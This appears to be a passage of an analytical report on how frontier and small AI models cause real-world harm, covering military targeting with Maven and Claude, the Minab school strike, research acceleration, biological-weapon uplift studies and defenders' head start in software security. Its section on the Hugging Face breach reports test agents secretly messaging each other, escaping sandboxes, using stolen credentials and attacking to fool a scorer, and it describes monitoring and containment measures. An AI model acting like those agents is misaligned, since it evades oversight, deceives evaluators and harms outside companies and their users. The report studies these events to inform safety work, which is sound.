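Frontier models could still affect drones indirectly, by helping people build them. Drone makers write a lot of software, and coding agents now help ordinary companies produce software faster. A large model could also label footage for training a small one, or generate artificial images of vehicles that cameras have rarely filmed. These uses are plausible, but there is little public evidence of how much drone makers rely on them.

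Some of the slowest steps wouldn't benefit much. ZIR System told Bondar that fitting its module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, partly because each design needs manual adjustment. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type to retrain its model. If retraining took another day, making it instant would cut the total from eight days to seven.

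Larger models may matter more before the drone takes off. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian conversations, and its founder estimates that it reduces the human labour involved by 99%. Its findings appear on a shared map that drone operators use to decide where to look. Such work, like that of the American military's Maven system, requires an understanding of language, and it can be done in a data centre out of jammers' range. A better model in the data centre could lead to more successful strikes without any change to the model on the drone.

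Advanced AI might also enable things that small models can't yet do. When Bondar wrote in 2025, Ukrainian developers had tried swarms, in which drones communicate and adapt to each other, only in small experiments. She expected true swarms to require substantial advances in AI. President Zelenskyy has since warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to NPR. Coordinating hundreds of drones against an opponent who reacts is much harder than following one truck for 500 metres. A drone doing this under jamming would still need a model small enough to carry.

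## Large language models in military target planning

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, a military software platform that then included Anthropic's Claude. Unlike a small model on a drone, Claude could work with reports, messages and data from many sources at once. If Claude made that pace possible, the Iran war is the best military evidence that the most advanced models determine AI's real-world impact.

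### How Maven works

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the platform that grew out of the project. The platform gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and shows it on one map. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to it.

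Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and analysts check the labels. When a user selects a target, a ranking algorithm lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and compares how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

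Much of the time saved comes from putting the data in one place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, recalled that analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software made only the gathering ten times as fast, the whole job would go nearly eight times as fast, even without a language model.

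### What Claude added

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude then supplied Maven's language-model functions until 2026. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can also ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations, ranked by importance, and get a new list once damage reports come in.

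| Step | What does it |
|---|---|
| Combining the data feeds | Conventional data software |
| Labelling objects in images | Computer vision |
| Ranking weapons for a target | Recommendation algorithm |
| Answering questions, reading documents, finding patterns across detections | Language model |
| Checking labels and ordering strikes | People |

Accounts of Claude's part in the Iran strikes differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, which could describe Claude, the older software or both. The Decoder later reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but it seems to have taken that figure from the number of targets struck. According to CBS News'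 *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using Claude.

### How much faster

CSIS calls the 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models added a further fivefold gain. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people.

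Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has given both the smallest and the largest figures. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, he said American forces carried out more than twice as many strikes per day as in earlier conflicts. In October, he said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (reported in Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four.

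| Claim | What it measures | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar on Fox News | Strikes per day | More than 2× |
| CSIS | Targets struck in a day | 10× |
| Unnamed official | Speed of targeting | 10× from vision, then 5× from language models |
| Army exercises | Size of the targeting staff | About 100× |
| Sankar in October | Hours spent planning | About 1,000× |

These claims are compatible, because planning can become a thousand times cheaper without increasing strikes much. If the official's two gains multiply, targeting became 50 times as fast, but strikes rose only tenfold even by CSIS's figure. Either the official overstated the gains or something other than targeting limited the campaign.

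The later pace of the war suggests that other limits mattered a lot. After three weeks, American forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS figure cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day. Maven presumably hadn't become slower, but aircraft need maintenance, munitions run low, and an attacker can choose the opening day's targets long in advance. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

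The exercises offer even less support for Claude's importance. They tested the whole system, and Palantir announced Claude's arrival only in November 2024, so Claude can explain little or none of the result. They also compared an exercise with a real war. The Iran campaign can't be used to separate the effects either. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters figure that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, so there are hardly any strikes without Maven for comparison.

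The official's fivefold estimate is therefore the only figure for the language model's effect alone, and the official was anonymous and gave no published measurements. There is good evidence that Maven as a whole greatly reduced the work of planning strikes, but very little evidence of how much of that reduction came from Claude.

### Replacing Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was an unplanned test of how much the choice of model matters. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Hours later, the military used Claude in the attack on Iran, as Olson (2026) noted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*.

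Removing it took months. In mid-March, Stanley said that even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had depended on one supplier and that adding a model to a classified network takes far more work than connecting to one online. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* adds that the military had to disentangle staff and knowledge as well as software.

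In September, Michael told reporters that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok much faster, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Neither man is neutral, since Michael's department was fighting Anthropic in court and Sankar's company, Palantir, sells software that lets customers switch models. But if they are even roughly right, other models could do the work, and Claude was hard to replace because it was built into a secure system.

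This is evidence against the importance of any one frontier model but not of frontier models generally, because most of the named replacements came from other leading developers. Sankar also mentioned Nemotron, an open-weight model from the chipmaker Nvidia, but didn't say how much of the work it does. If users rarely choose it, its availability is very weak evidence that open-weight models matter for that work.

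The short lag between open-weight and closed models is a better reason to think a cheaper model could do the job by now. Even if the lag is about ten months, the longest general estimate, the best open-weight models of December 2026 would be roughly level with the closed models of February, when the war began. These open-weight models could probably summarise reports and sort detections about as well as Claude did then. But some of the work may depend on skills that general tests don't capture, such as staying accurate across thousands of conflicting records. The military could test this by repeating one exercise with no language model, an old one, an open-weight one and the newest available, but nobody has published such a comparison.

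One official's experience suggests that access and tools can matter more than the choice of model. The official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's general-purpose AI service, which already offered ChatGPT and Grok but didn't let users build agents or connect a model to their email. This is one person's estimate, but the twelvefold difference is larger than the fivefold gain that the intelligence official attributed to language models.

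### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation.

The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the investigation. Erfan (2026) summarises its findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though they are more complicated than that headline. American databases still listed the site as military, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017 and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019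 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The Pentagon had since cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information, but it didn't.

People disagree about how much AI is to blame for the strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. RUSI calls the strike a human error caused by old data and careless checking. Officials quoted by the New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said commanders ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Palantir said it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software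 was at fault.

These accounts fit together fairly well. The original mistake was human, but a system that turns a database into a target list in minutes gives people less time to notice such mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the sites on a list are wrongly labelled and reviewers catch half of them. At 100 strikes a day, the military would hit a wrong site every two days. At 1,000 strikes a day, it would hit five a day, even if reviewers still caught half. If they had less time and caught only a quarter, it would hit seven or eight a day.

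Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warns that human approval could become a formality if people come to rely on the machine's recommendation. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up these errors if it simply copies existing procedures. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

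The military replies that people make the decisions and AI helps them decide better. Cooper said in March that the tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Asked about the school, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "we never target civilians", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That doesn't answer the criticism, which concerns mistakes. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, describes a more substantial later response, in which the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so that it can recheck old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian. Maven still can't correct the official databases.

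A more capable model might help a lot with these checks, since they involve comparing written notes, photographs and public sources that may contradict each other. But at Minab, someone would first have had to connect the system that held the analyst's note. There is also little evidence so far that AI has made American targeting safer. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or improved accuracy. His analysis covers Maven's early use in Somalia, long before Claude, and other changes in that campaign could explain the rise in deaths.

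Faster strikes have not produced a clear victory either. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

### Who could build a similar system

Palantir's Maven contract had a ceiling of more than $1 billion by May 2025, and the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget. At an assumed $500 each, $2.3 billion would buy 4.6 million small attack drones, about as many as Ukraine built in 2025. More than 100,000 people were using Maven by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

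The software is also useless without satellites and reconnaissance drones to supply its data, and without weapons to carry out its plans. A small armed group can buy a drone and learn to fly it, but planning 1,000 strikes faster doesn't help a group that can carry out only five. In the formula for expected harm, Maven mainly raises the number of attempts by a few very powerful actors, while cheap drones also raise the number of actors.

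RUSI notes that the armed forces of China, Russia, Ukraine and the UK also use AI in targeting. The language model may be the easiest part of an AI targeting system to obtain. A government that already has the sensors, weapons and trained staff could download an open-weight model and run it on its own classified network, where no developer could impose terms like Anthropic's or withdraw access.

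## Harms that begin with the most capable models

In nearly every case so far, someone outside the developer was using the model. But a model can also do harm while its developer is still testing it and nobody else has a copy. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a flaw in a program and build a working attack on it. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct connection to the internet. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold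 to customers with its safeguards on, played a smaller part.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but all of them could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. On 8 July agents in these tests began using it to leave each other messages, and some exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on its live servers and download four private code repositories.

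Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got out, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat.

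OpenAI (2026) said at first that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The three investigators did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry or the earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published.

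### Capability or containment

There is a good case that poor containment was to blame, because OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs were already leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the flaw they had used and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

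The test also gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and some of these may be impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and scaffold from its ordinary products.

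But a weaker model would probably have stayed in the same sandbox. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, which they found soon after OpenAI had closed a different one. OpenAI describes another case in which a model received conflicting instructions about where to post its results. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could publish them on a public website. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

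Training also contributed to the breach. OpenAI had told one agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it. The copy scored well, so training reinforced the behaviour. During one training run that helped produce the main model in the breach, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often. The breach therefore depended on models capable of escaping, training that had rewarded cheating, and a flaw in the sandbox.

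Someone who holds the diffusion view could fairly criticise OpenAI by replying that competent security would have prevented all this. The damage was also modest beside what criminals have done with models already on sale. The ShinyHunters affiliate, for instance, took data belonging to about 200 companies. But security has to improve as fast as the models do. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than you. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues in the same article that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests.

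### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Besides the breach, OpenAI cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "critical".

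OpenAI isolated its research computers more strictly and extended automated monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The company aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alarm concerns a serious security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a developer in a hurry has an incentive to skimp on it.

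OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out further measures in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects one. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In July, however, the slow part was noticing the problem, so a faster stop would have saved little of those 11 days. The automatic detection therefore probably matters more than the 35-second cutoff.

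All these measures protect against models running on OpenAI's own computers. If an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of it without monitoring or safeguards, which is roughly how OpenAI ran its agents in the test. OpenAI expects attackers to build such groups of agents on purpose. By then, the outcome will depend much more on how well companies like Hugging Face can defend themselves than on how one developer runs its tests.

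### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can also use its newest model to help build the next one. If this speeds up its research, a small lead over its rivals could become a large one, and dangerous new abilities could appear faster than people can test for them.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower when the leader's own AI doubles its pace of progress. If the follower continues at the old pace, a year later it will be behind by 18 months of progress at that pace. If the follower instead gets the same boost on reaching the point where the leader got it, six months later, the gap settles at 12 months of progress at the old pace. The follower is still six months behind on the calendar, but the difference in ability has doubled.

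In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as one of the figures frontier developers could publish so outsiders can follow their progress.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working alone). The 26% in the title is the share of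 work that Claude "led", meaning that it did most of the task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

Claude was therefore grading itself on behalf of a company that sells it. The jump from under 1% is also a weaker measure of the size of the improvement than it seems. If many tasks were just below the threshold between collaborating and leading in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all above it.

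A share of the work also doesn't translate directly into a gain in speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), assuming the 26% is a share of time. To double the speed, AI would have to save half of the total time, so nearly half of that saving would have to come from tasks that people still lead.

A separate investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the speed of progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on AI research probably explained most of the increase. METR notes that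 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. An outside evaluator's conclusion is stronger evidence than a company's estimate of itself, but readers can't check how METR reached it.

Anthropic redacted the information on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. If so, some of the leader's advantage is knowledge that would spread quickly once it got out.

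Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and argues that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic had told investors only that it might reach the threshold imminently. The threshold requires that progress has doubled in speed, and that the reasons plausibly include AI doing the research, not just more computing power. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, simple extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year.

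Faster research also leaves people less able to check it. According to 凤凰网, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems blocked about one in every 47,000 actions by its AI agents in August. The agents took more than a billion actions, so the system blocked over 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review around 50 of them. Many of the flagged transcripts may be harmless, but almost all of the checking now depends on AI.

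### Computing power and experiment time

Cotra's extrapolation works only if each improvement in AI keeps making research faster. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time however fast the coding is. These slow steps limit the total gain, as with the hospital that reads its scans faster. A commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa points out that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can speed up or replace that work, better coding tools can at most double their output.

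The agents need computing power too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time. The agents' skills are also uneven. They completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved the software for running models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks and people still decide what to pursue.

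These limits can change, though. An agent that finds a bug before an expensive training run starts saves the whole run, and a more efficient training method lets the same chips test more ideas. Better judgement about which experiment to run next would also help. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research projects. The two matched 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

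According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But a bottleneck can be hard to see until research runs into it. Research could well double in speed even if experiments take up half of a project, but it can't become ten times faster unless the experiments become much faster, cheaper or fewer. There is fairly good evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that the gains will compound.

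The leader's advantage would shrink if its rivals could download a model just as good at research. They would still need chips to run experiments, so this capability should reach well-funded companies and governments long before it is much use to an individual with a graphics card. A leader could also keep its best research model to itself, as Anthropic has largely done with Mythos, which would leave others nothing to download or distil. For both reasons, a lead in AI research may last longer than a lead in hacking.

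### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon requires every step to work, as in the invented five-step attack. A model that supplied the one ability a person lacked would raise their chance of success from zero. If 1,000 people a year each had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, there would be about a 10% chance each year that at least one of them succeeded. A fraudster with that success rate would soon give up, but a single successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people.

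In a 2025 AISI report cited by CSIS, frontier models beat experts' scores on a variety of biology and chemistry tests and did better than experts at some kinds of troubleshooting. The risk of misuse depends on whether the models can help people who lack this expertise. The two controlled studies that CSIS describes had different results on this question because they measured different things.

In one study, access to a frontier model multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable plan by 4.7. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate with the model depends on the rate without it. If 10% of those with only the internet had succeeded, about 34% would have succeeded with the model. If half had succeeded, the figure would be about 82%. Either increase would be large, but the result covers only written plans.

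The other, the laboratory trial with 153 people, found no significant effect. This result is more relevant because a protocol causes harm only if someone carries it out. But a trial of this size can miss effects that would matter. Suppose that half the participants had a model, that 5% of the people without one would finish, and that the model doubled this to 10%. About four people would finish in one group and eight in the other. Chance alone often produces a gap like that, so the trial would usually miss such a doubling, though it would probably detect a quadrupling. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that those models turned novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect.

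The models in that trial also date from mid-2025. Given the usual lag, the best open-weight models of December 2026 should be at least as capable as the closed models in the trial. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about what novices can do with open-weight models, which are already out of anyone's control, but little about frontier models such as Fable 5.2 or Astra.

That inference is uncertain because a general lag may not hold for laboratory advice. GLM-5.2 almost matched Mythos Preview on PhD-level science questions, but answering exam questions isn't the same as helping a beginner work out why an experiment failed. A new trial comparing today's best closed model, the best open-weight model and the internet alone would be much stronger evidence than more exam scores.

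### Materials and hands-on skill

Materials and practical skill may be bigger obstacles than knowledge. CSIS argues that AI can give sophisticated laboratory guidance but can't replace the biological materials or the physical experiments. Laboratory workers also have to learn technique through practice and repeat each step until it works. The laboratory trial fits this view well. Nuclear weapons are a clearer case, because no model can supply enriched uranium or the facilities to produce it.

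This objection is strongest for novices. In CSIS's ladder analogy, a trained scientist with a laboratory starts near the top, and a frontier model could supply the last missing rung. Such scientists are far rarer than novices, and most don't want to hurt anyone, so the danger may come from a few capable actors with access to the best model rather than from the thousands who could download a slightly worse one.

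A dangerous ability may also appear first in a specialised model rather than a general-purpose frontier one. In August 2026 researchers used models trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. CSIS stresses that this also took expert researchers, models adapted for the purpose, software to filter the designs, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory testing. The work is therefore no evidence that a novice could do the same.

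Once a dangerous biological ability is available in an open-weight model, the original developer's refusals and account bans no longer prevent people from using it. The physical obstacles remain, and they work equally well whichever model somebody has used. A company that checks orders for synthetic DNA, for example, doesn't need to know whether the customer consulted Claude, a retrained copy of GLM or a textbook. If materials and skill are as limiting as CSIS believes, the spread of such a model would add less risk than the number of its users implies. If they aren't, holding back the first model that crosses the threshold matters a great deal, but only until somebody publishes an equivalent.

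### What a quiet record can tell us

Nobody has yet used AI to cause a biological catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk has been constant since OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, the absence of a catastrophe rules out only a yearly risk above about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even 30 years without one would rule out only a risk above about 10% a year, which is far higher than almost anyone proposes.

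By the same arithmetic, the quiet record doesn't support alarm either. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% a year or 0.01% a year. The chance of four quiet years is 96% if the higher estimate is right and 99.96% if the lower one is. After seeing four quiet years, this person should lower the probability of the higher estimate only from 50% to 49%. Someone who began by thinking the higher estimate very unlikely should still think so. Whatever confidence either person has must come from something other than the record.

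The risk has not been constant, since the models of 2022 were far weaker than those of 2026. In most of the years that passed without major harm, hardly anyone considered the available models dangerous.

Uplift trials and smaller incidents are more informative than years without a major incident. Before July 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that AI agents would escape a test, organise themselves and attack another company. Agents then attacked Hugging Face, in what OpenAI calls the first known case of its kind. That breach should have raised estimates of the risk of such attacks far more than the years without one had lowered them. It should raise estimates of biological risk much less, because the agents needed only computers and were already running on them.

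## The time defenders have before a capability spreads

If a dangerous capability appears first in a few companies' models and reaches everyone else months later, people can use those months to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. She argues that using it well would limit misuse better than trying to stop dangerous models from ever spreading.

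Toner's reason is that reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power every year. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few enormous training runs. But to stop novices from getting AI help with an attack on a power grid, it has to restrict every model that reaches a fixed level of ability, however little computing power that takes. She compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

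Some advocates of open-source AI conclude that governments shouldn't attempt such controls. Toner replies that forgoing controls does nothing about the danger itself. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm that results from a given level of diffusion. Toner adds a deadline for this adaptation. In the formula for expected harm, adaptation mostly lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does, while the number of actors with access keeps growing.

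### What the buffer depends on

For the buffer to work, someone has to notice the capability, defenders have to get it before attackers do, a fix has to exist, and people have to install the fix before attackers catch up. Toner suggests that developers could gain time by delaying the wide release of a new capability, and researchers by getting better at forecasting it, so that preparation starts before it exists.

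She doesn't promise that this will be enough. The buffer may be too short, or the owners of critical infrastructure may find it too hard to overhaul their security. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving defenders no buffer at all. This is plausible, because better scaffolds have already improved cheap models' results at finding flaws.

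Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. Hugging Face, for example, had no time to prepare for OpenAI's agents, because the agents attacked it during the tests meant to measure what they could do.

### Project Glasswing

Software security offers the best measurements of how a buffer works. Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview's hacking ability, announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave defenders access through Project Glasswing. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

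Fasano and colleagues describe the project as a head start for defenders and say that similarly capable models have now arrived, citing Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If so, the head start lasted a little under five months. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3, which implies that it had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview. The head start may therefore have ended for some kinds of attack but not others.

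Z.ai also offered a head start, but a much shorter one. Axios reported that selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two weeks before Z.ai planned to publish the model's parameters. Anthropic says a serious flaw found with Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average. At that pace, a partner who used GLM-5.3 to find a serious flaw on the first day would typically finish fixing it just as the model became public.

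### Firefox in April 2026

Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, made some of the most productive use of early access. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* confirms that it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of them during work on a single release, Firefox 150. People outside Mozilla reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third by other methods. Mythos Preview therefore found roughly 73% of the total.

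CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* compares the 423 Firefox bugs Mozilla fixed in one month with roughly 420 fixes in the previous 14 months. Mozilla gives no 14-month total, but its monthly figures roughly support the comparison. It fixed 20 to 30 bugs a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) puts the 2025 average at 21.5 a month. If January 2026 matched that average, the 14-month total is about 380 to 400.

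Mozilla credits the improvement to both better models and its own better methods. In February, Anthropic used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla then built a scaffold that could run test cases to check whether a suspected bug was real, and connected it to its system for sorting, assigning and releasing fixes. It had this working before it got Mythos Preview.

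Firefox is also an unusually easy case for defenders. Mozilla was fixing its own code, more than 100 people contributed, and the browser downloads updates automatically. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but notes that a single serious bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser, because an attacker also has to get through other layers of defence. The count therefore shows that defenders with early access can fix many bugs quickly, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented.

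### Projects that cannot keep up

Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes. Figures from Anthropic's public dashboard for 22 May, reproduced by Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists on software security, showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known fixes. By 2 November, on Anthropic's figures, the share with a fix had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of the unfixed flaws had probably been reported too recently for anyone to expect a fix.

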